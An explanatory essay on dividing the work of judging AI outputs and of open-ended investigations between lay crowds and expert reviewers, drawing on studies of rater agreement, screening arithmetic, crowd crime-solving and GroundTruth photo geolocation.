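# Lay raters and expert reviewers in judging AI outputs: what expert-led crowdsourcing offers to oversight

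## How work is divided between lay raters and experts, and how the division is scored

In human evaluation of artificial intelligence, people judge what an AI system has produced, such as an answer to a medical question, a translation or a picture. Some are lay raters, who have no training in the subject and are paid or volunteer. Others are expert reviewers, who have professional training in it and whose judgement serves as a check or a standard. Crowdsourcing, which splits a task among many people over the internet, can combine the two groups by having a large crowd search and a few experts check what the crowd has found. Whether this division improves the judging of AI outputs depends a good deal on where each group tends to make mistakes.

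*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes several stages at which developers rely on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the main model to score well by those predictions. Safety classifiers, which sort content into safe and unsafe, learn from human labels. Benchmarks use human ratings as the correct answers when scoring a model. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and someone has to judge whether they succeeded. At every stage, developers assume that human judgements, suitably averaged, carry valid information about what the system should do. According to Jafari and colleagues, most of the major papers on learning from human feedback do not report how much their annotators agreed.

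Expert judgement costs far more than crowd labour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reported that recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on checking automated judges, reports rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, on tasks that can take several hours each. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which compared ways of labelling the opinions in short texts, ratings from three crowdworkers cost about £0.41 per example in total, including platform fees, and the crowdworkers finished each study within two days.

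Experts are expensive, and they are also scarce and read slowly. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of automated grading for university-level mathematics, recruited 48 people with doctoral-level training, who spent more than 1,000 hours on AI-written proofs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked members of 44 occupations to compare pieces of professional work, some by people and some by AI models, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The team listed cost among the study's limitations and built a stand-in for the experts, an LLM judge, which is a language model that rates another model's output against written criteria. The judge agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, but the team still recommended human experts. The harder underlying problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is how people can supervise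 AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided.

Finding a fault and confirming it are separate jobs. Exploration means searching widely for possible answers, faults or objections and putting up with many false leads. Verification means deciding whether one lead is correct. Someone whose leads are wrong nine times in ten can still be a useful explorer if the tenth is something nobody else had noticed, but a verifier who was wrong that often would be useless. In expert-led crowdsourcing, experts therefore set the task and make the final decision, while a crowd does much of the searching. In *Designing for Collaborative Sensemaking*, Goyal (2015) proposed this arrangement for solving crimes.

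### Three kinds of expertise

Studies in this field use the word "expert" in at least three senses. It can mean someone with subject training, such as a physician or a mathematician; someone who knows a rating policy, such as a content moderator who has learned a company's rules on violent imagery; or someone who has personally experienced a harm. Learning a rating policy requires no degree and may take only days. People who have experienced a harm may recognise a slur or a stereotype that a well-trained outsider misses. Only people with subject training are expert reviewers in the sense defined above. A rater with neither subject training nor policy training counts as a lay rater, whatever her personal experience.

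Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, came close to comparing policy knowledge with experience. They used 1,000 prompts, each paired with an image an AI system had made from it. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each pair. The team then recruited 637 more raters, balanced across 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, so that each pair received 20 to 30 new judgements. Compared with this larger pool, the policy raters missed many images that showed bias, and fewer that were violent or sexually explicit. Judgements also differed by ethnicity within the pool. Of the 450 bias pairs, simulated five-person panels of South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 that panels drawn from everyone else would have passed as safe.

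Two features of the design weaken the comparison. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the policy raters' backgrounds, so, as they acknowledge, they could not separate the effect of policy training from the effect of who those raters were. They also deliberately chose pairs that had split earlier opinion, favouring cases where the person who submitted the image called it unsafe and most policy raters disagreed. Policy raters will therefore miss more in this set than they would in ordinary work. The comparison is still decent evidence that a rater can know the rules well and overlook a class of harm.

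The kinds also mix within one person. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study judged by what the team calls a framework, a way of working shaped by guidelines and by each clinician's professional, personal and cultural history.

### The terms of the score

When the task is to flag faulty outputs, sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that a rater or procedure flags, and specificity is the share of sound outputs that it leaves unflagged. A rater who flags everything has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so neither measure is very informative alone.

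When several people rate the same item, their votes have to be combined into one decision. Under the any-vote rule, an item counts as flagged if at least one rater flags it, so a lone objector can decide the result. The majority-vote rule requires more than half of the raters to flag it. The any-vote rule catches more faults but also raises more false alarms.

Inter-rater reliability is how far raters agree on the same items. Simple percentage agreement can overstate it, because two people who both pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this. On both, 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between items rather than differences between raters. In *When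 Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers and experts rated how empathic a set of messages was. The median weighted kappa between the groups (a version that treats near misses as partial agreement) was 0.33, and the crowd rated more generously. This figure doesn't show which group was right, and even high agreement wouldn't prove the ratings correct, since raters can share a blind spot.

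Researchers need a reference standard to compute sensitivity, meaning an answer they treat as correct when they score raters. They often use an expert's judgement, which works where experts agree. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated the same 360 AI responses about mental health and reached intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) of only 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40. In such a field, a lay rating scored as wrong may only mean that the rater agreed with a psychiatrist who wasn't consulted.

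### A screen followed by a check

An invented example shows what can be gained and lost by dividing the work. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are faulty and 950 are sound. Lay raters have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.80, while experts have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. For now, we assume that the two groups' mistakes are independent, so an expert is as likely to miss a fault that a lay rater missed as one that the lay rater caught.

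The lay raters first flag 40 of the 50 faulty outputs (0.80 × 50) and wrongly flag 190 of the 950 sound ones (0.20 × 950). The experts then review only these 230 outputs. They confirm 36 of the 40 real faults (0.90 × 40) and wrongly confirm about 10 of the 190 sound outputs as faulty (0.05 × 190).

If the experts read all 1,000 outputs instead, they find 45 faults and raise about 48 false alarms. If they have time for only 230 and pick them at random, they find about 10 of the 11 or 12 faults in that sample.

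So the screen more than triples what the experts find in the same reading time. At an hour an item it saves 770 hours compared with a full reading, and at the top rate advertised for attorneys that comes to $308,000. It also costs nine faults. Of the 14 that slip through, the lay raters passed ten and the experts dismissed four, because a fault survives the procedure only if both groups catch it. The general formulas are short:

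sensitivity of the sequence = lay sensitivity × expert sensitivity = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

specificity of the sequence = lay specificity + (1 − lay specificity) × expert specificity = 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.99

The same arithmetic applies to medical testing. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, recommends starting with a highly sensitive test and following it with a highly specific one. The second test can acceptably be slow and costly because few people need it. By that advice, a single lay rater at 0.80 is a poor first stage. Using three lay raters per output would improve it in a way that depends on the voting rule.

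| Procedure | Outputs experts read | Faults found (of 50) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lay rater, then experts | 230 | 36 | about 10 |
| Three lay raters, any vote, then experts | about 513 | about 45 | about 23 |
| Three lay raters, majority vote, then experts | about 144 | about 40 | about 5 |
| Experts on a random 230 | 230 | about 10 | about 11 |
| Experts on everything | 1,000 | 45 | about 48 |

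With the any-vote rule, the experts find about as many faults as they would by reading everything, while doing half the reading. The majority rule does better than the single rater in every column. But the gains from extra votes also assume that the three lay raters err independently of one another, which people who share a misconception do not. False alarms also make up a larger share of confirmed faults when faults are rarer. With 5 faulty outputs in the 1,000 instead of 50, the single-rater sequence would confirm about 4 real faults alongside the same 10 false alarms.

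Experts never review the 770 outputs that the lay raters passed, so the ten faults among them go unrecorded. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in medicine, where it is called partial verification. When only people with a positive first test go on to the definitive one, naive estimates of accuracy are biased. The remedy is to have experts read a random sample of the outputs that lay raters passed. This is tedious, since in this example they would read an average of 77 outputs to find one fault.

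### When the groups' mistakes are related

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (2025) acknowledges that researchers commonly assume results are independent because this simplifies the mathematics, and that real results may be correlated. There is a particular reason to doubt the assumption for lay raters and experts, since the usual argument for using lay raters is that they notice things experts do not. If that is true, the faults experts miss will disproportionately be the ones lay raters bring them.

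Suppose first that the experts still catch 45 of the 50 faults overall and so miss five. In the worst case, all five are among the 40 faults the lay raters flagged, and the sequence finds 35. This is the minimum because the combined sensitivity is never lower than the sum of the two sensitivities minus one, a limit that *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives for any two tests that must both come out positive. In the best case, the experts miss only faults that the lay raters also missed, and the sequence finds 40. Independence gave 36, so under this assumption the experts' habits of thought reduce the total by at most one fault, which seems too few to worry about.

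The reassurance depends, however, on the measured figure of 0.90. Suppose that 10 of the 50 faults fall outside the experts' training, and that experts reject every flag of that kind as a misunderstanding. They confirm 90% of the flagged faults among the other 40. If lay raters flag 80% of both kinds, they pass on 32 familiar faults and 8 unfamiliar ones. The experts confirm about 29 of the familiar faults and none of the unfamiliar ones, so the sequence finds 29 of the 50 faults, a sensitivity of 0.58.

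If the reference standard came from other experts with the same training, the ten unfamiliar faults would be recorded as sound outputs without anyone knowing they were faulty. The experts would score 36 out of 40 (0.90), and the sequence would score 29 out of 40 (0.72), as planned. The lay raters' eight correct objections would count as false alarms, but would lower their measured specificity only from 0.80 to 0.79. An unusual lay finding looks the same as an ordinary lay error in such data, no matter how much is collected. Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the experts' shared judgement, such as a later event, a physical measurement or a reviewer from another field.

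### Accepting a flag from either group

The alternative is to accept a flag from either group, so that a fault escapes only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, both miss one of the 50 faults (0.20 × 0.10 × 50), and the procedure finds 49. However, it raises 228 false alarms, compared with 10 when both groups must agree. Most of the saving in expert time also disappears, because experts now have to read the 770 outputs that the lay raters passed.

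Related errors push the two rules in opposite directions. As Fanshawe and colleagues explain, the either-group rule gains sensitivity when the two tests tend to miss different cases, while a rule that requires both loses it. Keeping the overall sensitivities at 0.80 and 0.90:

| Where the experts' five misses fall | Faults found if both must flag | Faults found if either may flag |
|---|---|---|
| On faults the lay raters also missed | 40 | 45 |
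| Independently | 36 | 49 |
| On faults the lay raters flagged | 35 | 50 |

A sequence therefore works best when lay raters make the same kinds of judgments as experts, but less well and at lower cost. When lay raters see things differently, requiring experts to agree with them filters out the views they were asked to contribute.

The top row has a counterpart in real data. Fanshawe and colleagues studied patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice, counting a positive result on either test as positive. One test had a sensitivity of 0.90, and a second would have raised it to 0.99 if the two tests' errors were independent. But the second test found no more cancers, because the one patient with cancer whom the first test missed tested negative again, and it added 48 false alarms among 1,299 people without cancer. The data included only ten cancers, so the estimate is imprecise,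 but the case shows how a second test can repeat the first one's miss. A second expert with the same training as the first may also add little.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares the two arrangements in organisations. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at each level, while in a polyarchy any of several units can approve it. The paper shows how the structure changes the mix of good projects rejected and bad ones accepted. In a 1984 working-paper version, Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were more plausible. That preference does not automatically apply to fault-finding, where faults may be rare and each false alarm takes up somebody's time. In the invented example, moving from the sequence to the either-group rule finds 13 more faults and adds about 218 false alarms, or roughly 17 for each extra fault. That is too many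 if the fault is a clumsy sentence, but may be well worth accepting if the fault is in a chatbot's reply to someone in danger.

An organisation can take a middle course between the two rules by keeping the experts' check but giving rejected lay flags a second review. *QEDBENCH* used two safeguards of this sort: a third expert settled disagreements between the first two, and graders were instructed to give full credit to any complete proof, even if its approach differed from the reference solution's. The instruction adds almost no cost. Hiring a third expert is more expensive, and it helps with unfamiliar faults only if that expert does not share the habits of the first two.

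## Open-ended investigations: amateurs propose leads and professionals decide

In an investigation, someone has to think of a possible explanation before anyone can check it, whereas a person rating an AI's answer already has the answer in front of them. Exploration is therefore a larger part of an investigation, and researchers were trying to hand it to crowds well before chatbots existed.

Willett, Heer and Agrawala designed an early workflow of this kind for analysts with more data than they could look through. A journalist with employment figures for several hundred US cities, for example, might pick out charts that show something odd, such as a city that departs from the national trend. Paid crowd workers look at each chart, propose a reason for the oddity and link to a web page that supports it. Other workers score the explanations from 0 to 5 for how clear and specific they are and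 whether they answer the question. The journalist then decides which explanations to pursue. Li, Manns and colleagues (2019) reviewed this work in *Dropping the Baton?* and reported that 63% of responses were useful in the best results.

So much material creates a new job, which is reading it. In a follow-up, Willett, Ginosar and colleagues, in *Identifying Redundancy and Exposing Provenance in Crowdsourced Data Analysis*, collected 156 explanations for 12 charts from 93 workers. Many repeated one another in different words. In the team's example, four workers explain job growth in El Paso by a medical complex, a medical centre at the university, construction on campus and new campus buildings, and all four turn out to mean the same hospital project. The team asked ten workers to sort each chart's explanations into groups, and software then chose the one worker's grouping that best matched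 everybody else's. On a scale where 1 means identical, the chosen groupings scored 0.86 against those of three experts, who scored 0.84 against one another. (The experts were also authors of the paper, and leaving everything ungrouped already scored 0.68, since many explanations had no duplicate.)

None of these measurements shows whether an explanation was true. Crowd workers judged clarity and spotted repetition, while the analyst had to judge truth with the help of some rough signs. Willett and colleagues suggest that an explanation deserves more attention when several workers propose it independently. They also trust explanations that paraphrase a reputable source more than those workers reasoned out themselves. This is sensible for a question about jobs in El Paso, but it makes the workflow better at saving an analyst's time than at finding ideas no one has published.

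### When novices run every step

Li and colleagues removed the analyst entirely. They hired 325 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to solve a fictional terrorist plot adapted from a training exercise for intelligence analysts. The workers knew the attackers' names, the weapon and the time of the attack, and had to find the target, the New York Stock Exchange. The evidence was 15 reports, ten relevant and five deliberately misleading.

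The work had five steps, each done by new workers: picking out the relevant reports, extracting facts, sorting the facts by possible target, choosing the most likely target and writing up the case. In one version, each worker at the first step saw only one report, and three workers voted on whether to keep each report. They kept seven of the ten relevant reports and two of the misleading ones. They dropped the report about the stock exchange, so workers at the later steps could not find the answer. The workers who chose the target picked an apartment in Queens that was listed under two of the attackers' aliases.

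Lack of context explains some of this. Two relevant reports used aliases for the attackers that only another report explained, and a worker who saw one report at a time could not know this. Workers who read all 15 together kept all ten relevant reports, along with four of the five misleading ones. But the next step overwhelmed them, and they extracted only seven facts, none about the stock exchange. Their chain ended in Springfield, Virginia.

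Discarding relevant material did more harm later than letting irrelevant material through. Later workers sometimes threw out irrelevant material because nothing tied it to the known facts, which Li and colleagues call an accidental cure. But no later step could recover a report that a majority vote had discarded. The any-vote rule would have kept the stock exchange report if even one of its three readers had thought it relevant. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that passing on more material is worth the extra noise.

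Most workers also assumed that the material they received was correct, so they passed on earlier mistakes. One worker wrote that an attacker was going to collect a carpet, when he owned the carpet shop, and later workers repeated the error in their write-ups. The final write-up connected all six key facts when the researchers supplied correct material at the start of each step, but contained just one when workers used the crowd's own material.

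Supplying correct material is like having a perfect expert repair every hand-off, so the comparison shows roughly the most that expert checking could gain. Li and colleagues did not test real experts in this role. They also used a single mystery and ran each version more or less once, with only three workers reading the full set of reports. The exact numbers would probably change if the study were repeated, but an early omission would still be permanent because of how the chain is designed.

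### Goyal's proposal and the SAVANT experiments

In Li and colleagues' study the novices are the weak point, but Goyal saw weaknesses in both groups. He argued in a 2015 proposal that experts know more about crime but may analyse it with bias, while non-experts may offer unconventional views but lack training and need direction. He imagined investigators sending small tasks to a crowd, whose answers would support or challenge the investigators' theories. He was unsure how much of the case file each person should see, because someone who sees only a small part cannot see the overall pattern, and someone who sees all of it needs expertise to know where to start. Li and colleagues' workers later ran into both problems.

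The proposal was a research plan written for a meeting of doctoral students, and it contains no results from a mixed crowd of experts and non-experts.

Its claim about expert bias is plausible, and some cases support it. *Effects of Sensemaking Translucence on Distributed Collaborative Analysis* (Goyal and Fussell, 2016) describes the murder of a police informant who was a potential witness against his own boss. Police ignored the boss, who had a motive and an opportunity, and charged another man, who spent five years in prison before he was exonerated. Amateurs can make the same mistake, even without professional habits. *Designing Tools for Collaborative Sensemaking During Complex Crime Analysis* (Goyal, 2017) describes how Reddit users tried to solve the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Once one user had named a suspect, others looked for evidence that fitted and ignored the rest, and they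 publicly accused the wrong person.

By 2015, Goyal had tested only software, a program called SAVANT in which people read case files and arrange notes about them on a screen. Goyal, Leshed and Fussell's *Effects of Visualization and Note-taking on Sensemaking and Analysis* (2013) reports the first experiment, in which participants played detectives. A diagram of links in the data helped them solve the crime, but a notepad did not. The next two experiments used pairs of university students in separate cubicles. Each student had about half the evidence on a set of fictional murders, and the pair had an hour or slightly less to name a serial killer from about 40 people.

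Goyal, Leshed and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Implicit Sharing in Collaborative Analysis*, tested 34 pairs of students trying to identify a killer. In half the pairs, partners automatically saw each other's notes, while the rest had to share information by chat. Students with shared notes recalled an average of 3.47 relevant clues instead of 2.11, but were no more likely to name the killer. Partners who shared notes also recalled more of the same clues, and Goyal and colleagues suspected that pairs were dwelling on what they had already found.

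Goyal and Fussell tried to counter that in the 2016 version by adding a window where partners listed their theories, with evidence for and against each. They also added a row of small figures, one for each suspect, which darkened whenever somebody mentioned that suspect's name. A figure that stayed blank could alert partners to a suspect they had not yet considered. Of the students with these features, 75% named the killer, compared with 30% of those without.

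| Experiment | Version of SAVANT | Students who named the killer |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, 34 pairs | Private notes and chat | 74% |
| 2014, 34 pairs | Shared notes and chat | 62% |
| 2016, 20 pairs | Shared notes and chat | 30% |
| 2016, 20 pairs | Shared notes and chat, theory window, suspect figures | 75% |

The two middle rows describe nearly the same tool on nearly the same task, but the second group did half as well as the first. If it had matched the earlier 62%, the new features would have looked only modestly useful. Students in 2016 had 50 minutes instead of 60, which may explain part of the drop. Chance could explain much more of it, since only ten pairs used each version.

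The students' comments also give only mixed support to the idea that the window reduced bias. Most used it to record conclusions they had already reached, and avoided adding evidence against a theory they had agreed on with their partner. Several, however, used the figures to check whether they were spending too long on one person. The students with the extra features solved the case more often but rated their workspace as less useful than the others rated theirs (2.95 against 3.68 out of 5), which suggests that people who take part in an investigation are poor judges of which method helps them.

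All the participants in the two paired experiments were students, so the results are not direct evidence about professionals' biases or about combining professionals with a crowd. Goyal's dissertation describes three laboratory studies and leaves the crowdsourcing workflow to future work. The later attempts to combine professionals with a crowd came from Virginia Tech. A 2022 dissertation there, *Supporting and Transforming High-Stakes Investigations with Expert-Led Crowdsourcing*, covers two systems in which experts direct a crowd, GroundTruth for locating photographs and CuriOSINTy for identifying and debunking misinformation. It also covers a real criminal investigation.

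### CrowdSolve

In October 2019, more than 250 true-crime enthusiasts spent four days in Seattle working on two unsolved cases from Thurston County, Washington. One woman had disappeared in 2009, and the other was found dead in 2007. Venkatagiri, Gautam and Luther (2021) studied the event in *CrowdSolve*, a paper that shares its name. Two of them attended throughout, observed for about 60 hours and helped interview 30 people, including organisers, experts, relatives of the victims and attendees.

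Professionals controlled most of the event. Red Seat Ventures, the company behind it, chose the cases with a committee of investigators and detectives, who considered whether a crowd could make any difference or whether a case depended entirely on something like DNA. One organiser spent 350 to 400 hours putting the police files in order. Experts, including retired US marshals and forensic specialists, taught 45-minute sessions on subjects such as the autopsy and the suspects' statements. Attendees, who had paid between $329 and $799, then formed teams of eight to ten to answer the experts' questions and add their own theories. They signed confidentiality agreements and returned their printed files every evening. The experts alone drew the final conclusions.

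A retired detective at the event said that being an expert "doesn't mean that we don't get tunnel vision". Goyal makes the same argument, and the detective has the professional habits it concerns. However, she was one of the organisers, and nobody at the event measured tunnel vision. The organisers also worried about tunnel vision in the attendees. A suspect in the disappearance had allegedly confessed in an emergency call and later withdrawn the confession. The organisers added the second case partly because they feared that this would steer the crowd.

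The best-documented lead came from someone who pointed out that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police keep a paint database. Police had collected paint flakes in one of the cases, and investigators might learn the make and model of the car by analysing a flake and comparing it with the database. The lead detective told Venkatagiri and colleagues that he had not thought of some of the suggestions he received, and that he planned to follow this one up.

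This is a gain for exploration, but an easy one to verify. The detective could see the use of a paint database as soon as he heard about it, and it did not require him to give up any belief about the case. He thought the woman found in 2007 had died because of her involvement with drugs and the people around them. A lead that pointed to a different explanation would have been a harder test of whether professionals can recognise a good idea that conflicts with their own, but Venkatagiri and colleagues do not describe one.

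It is also unclear how far the paint lead counts as a lay contribution. The researchers interviewed 15 attendees, including two private investigators, a forensic mental health specialist and a clinical psychologist, as well as a musician and a tax accountant. A crowd of 250 contains people with unusual knowledge, some of it from their work. That is a good reason to ask a crowd, but it differs from the idea that untrained people notice things experts miss because of their training.

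Verification was the bottleneck, as about 75 people in ten teams competed for the experts' attention during the working sessions. One attendee complained that a single table could keep an expert for the whole session, and the researchers saw experts repeatedly answer the same question. An expert who divided a two-hour session equally among the ten teams would have had twelve minutes for each. The experts also did not seem to write down the leads they heard. The organisers made their only structured attempt to collect them on the last day, after some attendees had gone home.

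Venkatagiri and colleagues recommend giving each team a leader to help decide which questions to take to the experts. This would save time. But it would also add another step at which an unusual idea could be dropped before an expert saw it, as the stock exchange report was in the vote, unless the leader passed on the ideas the team had rejected.

A few attendees visited the place where the woman's body had been found, and one posted photographs of it in the event's private Facebook group. Another attendee worried about people hanging around outside the homes of possible suspects. The organisers had warned against such behaviour, partly because it could endanger a later prosecution. Exploration depends on tolerating false leads. In data analysis a false lead wastes an analyst's time, but in a murder case it can bring strangers to an innocent person's home, so tolerating false leads is safe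 only while they stay among the participants. Venkatagiri and colleagues knew of no leak from the event when they wrote.

All the groups involved considered CrowdSolve a success by their own standards. The detective had new ideas, the families felt that people were paying attention to the cases again, and the attendees felt they had helped. The example of the SAVANT students is a reason not to rely on such impressions. Both cases were still unsolved when the study came out, but this is weak evidence against CrowdSolve because detectives had already failed to solve them for a decade.

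The more serious difficulty is that the evidence is ethnographic and has no comparison group. The visiting experts were also new to the files, and the detective credited both them and the attendees with ideas he had not had. Before any results were in, he said the experts alone were worth the money. Perhaps six visiting specialists with well-organised files and a few quiet days would have produced the same leads. To find out, organisers could give the same files to such a panel and to a crowd with its experts, and have the detective mark which leads were new to him without knowing which group produced them. Until someone does this, we know from CrowdSolve that an expert-led crowd can produce a useful lead, but not whether it produces more of them than the experts would alone.

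### Ranking leads by popularity

After the event, the organisers compiled the attendees' views into a report for the police. It mostly listed possible culprits and next steps, ranked by how many attendees held each view. The organisers said the detectives received it enthusiastically. The ranking has a flaw as a way of using a crowd for exploration.

If many people separately reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, their agreement is some sign that the evidence supports it. Willett and colleagues' advice about repeated explanations rests on this reasoning. Their workers answered separately, whereas CrowdSolve's attendees had spent days in discussion. During the final session, the facilitators also projected attendees' answers on a large screen as live word clouds. All the attendees had learned about the cases from the same experts, so some of the most popular views were probably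 the experts' own.

Unequal access to the evidence distorts the count further. The organisers split the crowd into three groups and gave each a different part of the file. An idea that depended on one group's pages could at first occur to only about a third of the attendees, however good it was. An idea that depended on rare outside knowledge, such as the existence of a Canadian paint database, might occur to only one person. That lead seems to have reached the detective through conversation, and it would have started near the bottom of a ranking by popularity.

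One of Li and colleagues' workers made the same mistake on a small scale, dismissing the stock exchange as a target because it rarely came up in the evidence.

Popularity is also a poor guide to which leads will help the police, because a lead helps only if it is both right and new to them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 attendees favour a lead with a 30% chance of being right and a 95% chance that detectives have already looked into it. If being right and being new are independent, its chance of helping is 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5%. One attendee has an odd idea with a 5% chance of being right and a 40% chance that detectives have already considered it. Its chance of helping is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%, twice that of the popular lead.

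In practice, odd ideas may do much worse than 5%, and a crowd of 250 can produce hundreds of them, so a detective can't simply start from the bottom of the list. But duplicate ideas can be grouped without ranking the groups by size. If the groups are accurate, this saves reading time without losing any ideas. Willett and colleagues' interface sorts its groups by their scores for clarity and specificity, so a well-explained idea from one worker can appear above a vague one from ten. The interface also lets analysts filter by frequency, which would again put rare ideas at a disadvantage.

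A better CrowdSolve report would have included a second list for leads that only one or two people proposed, each with the page of the file or the outside source behind it. The detective could quickly cross off those he already knew about. If too many remained to check, he could examine a random sample to see whether any were worth an hour of his time.

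## Locating photographs: crowds search satellite images and experts confirm the match

Journalists, police and human rights researchers use geolocation, the work of finding where someone took a photo or video, to check whether it shows what somebody claims. A detective on a cold case, such as those at CrowdSolve, may wait years to learn whether a lead was right. A geolocation is easier to check because there is one right place, and once investigators have found it, they can compare its buildings and roads with those in the picture.

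Experts locating a photograph begin with clues in the image, such as road signs or shop names. If these only narrow the location to a city or district, they search satellite images of that area piece by piece, which can take days and may fail. Luther, in *Solving AI’s last-mile problem with crowd-augmented expert work*, proposes a form of expert-led crowdsourcing for this search, since a crowd can make many comparisons at once without tiring.

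### From photograph to heatmap

*GroundTruth* (Venkatagiri, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which crowd workers search satellite images for the place shown in a photograph and an expert confirms the match. The expert first draws the scene as it would look from above, including roads, building outlines and perhaps a few trees. She estimates the drawing's width in metres and marks a rectangular search area on the map. The system divides this area into cells as wide as the drawing, so that anyone can compare the two at the same scale. It then gives the cells to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in blocks of 16.

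Each worker sees the drawing, turned to a random angle, beside a satellite view of one cell, and presses either "Yes/Maybe" or "No". Three workers judge every cell. A heatmap on the expert's map shows how many "Yes/Maybe" votes each cell received, from red for none to dark green for three. The expert searches the same map while the heatmap fills in. She can open a cell of any colour, exclude it or declare it the match.

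The workers see only the expert's drawing, not the photograph. Novices find it hard to picture how a street seen from the ground would look from the air, and the drawing shows them. It also lets an investigator keep a sensitive image private. But workers can't point out clues in the photograph that the expert overlooked, so this design leaves little room for the unconventional lay views that Goyal hoped for.

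### Why one vote keeps a cell alive

An earlier study, *Supporting Image Geolocation with Diagramming and Crowdsourcing* (Kohler, Purviance and Luther, 2017), tested the drawings and the voting in two experiments with a total of 1,080 workers. Each worker judged 16 cells, only one of which contained the target location in Brasília, Charlotte or Los Angeles. The researchers then put the workers into random groups of three. In pilot studies, they had tried several ways of combining votes, including a majority vote, and the any-vote rule, which they call the one-yes rule, had worked best.

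The rule suits a search with a single right answer because discarding the target is a much worse mistake than keeping a wrong cell. The expert can check a wrong cell and move on, but if the workers discard the target, she can check every remaining cell without finding it or learning why. In one condition of the first experiment, only one worker recognised the target in 75% of the groups, and a majority vote would have discarded it in all of those groups.

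In the second experiment, groups with a drawing kept the target 98.3% of the time, but they also kept 51.3% of the wrong cells. If the three workers erred independently, a rough calculation suggests that each said yes to the target about 74% of the time and to a wrong cell about 21% of the time. A majority vote among three such workers would keep only 12% of the wrong cells, giving the expert a much shorter list, but it would lose the target in about one search in six.

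The heatmap partly avoids this dilemma, because the expert can open the cells with three votes first, then two, then one. Ranking by votes is also safer here than in the CrowdSolve report, because every cell gets the same number of readers and the right cell is useful even if the expert had already thought of it. But the order is only a rough guide. Of the 59 groups that kept the target in the second experiment's drawing condition, 34 had it among their top-voted cells.

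### What the crowd needs to see

Kohler and colleagues compared drawings with different amounts of detail in the first experiment, and a medium-detail drawing with the original photograph in the second. Each row below covers 60 groups of three.

| Experiment | What workers saw | Groups that kept the target | Wrong cells kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Low-detail drawing (roads only) | 55 | 64% |
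| First | Medium-detail drawing (adds building outlines and road markings) | 59 | 42% |
| First | High-detail drawing (adds building details and plants) | 55 | 51% |
| Second | Medium-detail drawing | 59 | 51% |
| Second | Photograph | 47 | 47% |
| Second | Both | 54 | 48% |

Workers using the photograph ruled out about half the area, as the other groups did, but in 13 of 60 searches the area they ruled out included the target. Workers who had both the photograph and the drawing spent 72% of their time on the photograph, although it was less helpful. The drawing's advantage over the photograph is statistically solid, but the differences between levels of detail could easily be chance, so the medium-detail drawing is only a sensible default.

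A larger reservation about the 98.3% is that a member of the research team made the drawings while looking at satellite images of the right place. An investigator has to draw from the photograph alone, because she doesn't yet know where it was taken. The figure is therefore close to the best a crowd could do with an ideal drawing.

### Eleven experts and a live crowd

Venkatagiri and colleagues tried the whole procedure with 11 experts and 567 crowd workers. The experts included journalists, a police investigator and a military analyst, and all had verified or located images at least weekly for a year or more. Each chose a different street-level image of a place with no landmark or road name, spent up to ten minutes drawing it, and then had half an hour to find the place. The researchers supplied a search area, which the experts divided into 144 to 288 cells. The area contained the target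 in ten sessions, and the researchers deliberately left it out of the other.

| | Expert chose the correct cell | Expert chose a wrong cell |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd kept the correct cell | 4 | 3 |
| Crowd ruled it out | 2 | 1 |

On average, the crowd removed 43% of the area. It kept the correct cell in seven of ten sessions, well short of the near-perfect record with ideal drawings. Luther reports that the crowd and expert together located the image in all but one case, which is true if success by either counts. That is a generous count, because the crowd gets credit for leaving the correct cell among the hundred or so that remain. An investigator has to name one place, and the experts named the right one six times.

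The most instructive failure involved a military analyst with more than 15 years' experience, whom Venkatagiri and colleagues call John. He was searching a dense part of Bangkok. All three workers had voted for the correct cell, and John opened it and thought it might be a match. He then ruled it out because some features looked wrong from the satellite's angle. Near the end of his time, he chose a cell 700 metres away.

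Excluding a place when the details don't fit is normally good practice, but here it led an expert to discard the right answer. The crowd's votes didn't make his job easy, since about 18 cells had three votes each, going by the study's percentages. The software may also have contributed, because workers had a "Yes/Maybe" button while the expert could only exclude a cell or declare it found. John and two other experts, all of whom had chosen wrong cells, said they would have liked a "Possibly" button.

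Two experts found locations that the crowd missed. Aqwam Hanifan, an Indonesian reporter, had drawn features that appeared in neither the photograph nor the satellite image, and none of the three workers matched his drawing to the right cell. He found it himself in ten minutes. The one-yes rule protects against a single careless worker, but not against a faulty drawing that all three workers use. Benjamin Decker, a researcher at Harvard, recognised his location within three minutes, before the crowd had voted on it. Both men would have missed the target if they had waited for the votes and opened only the surviving cells.

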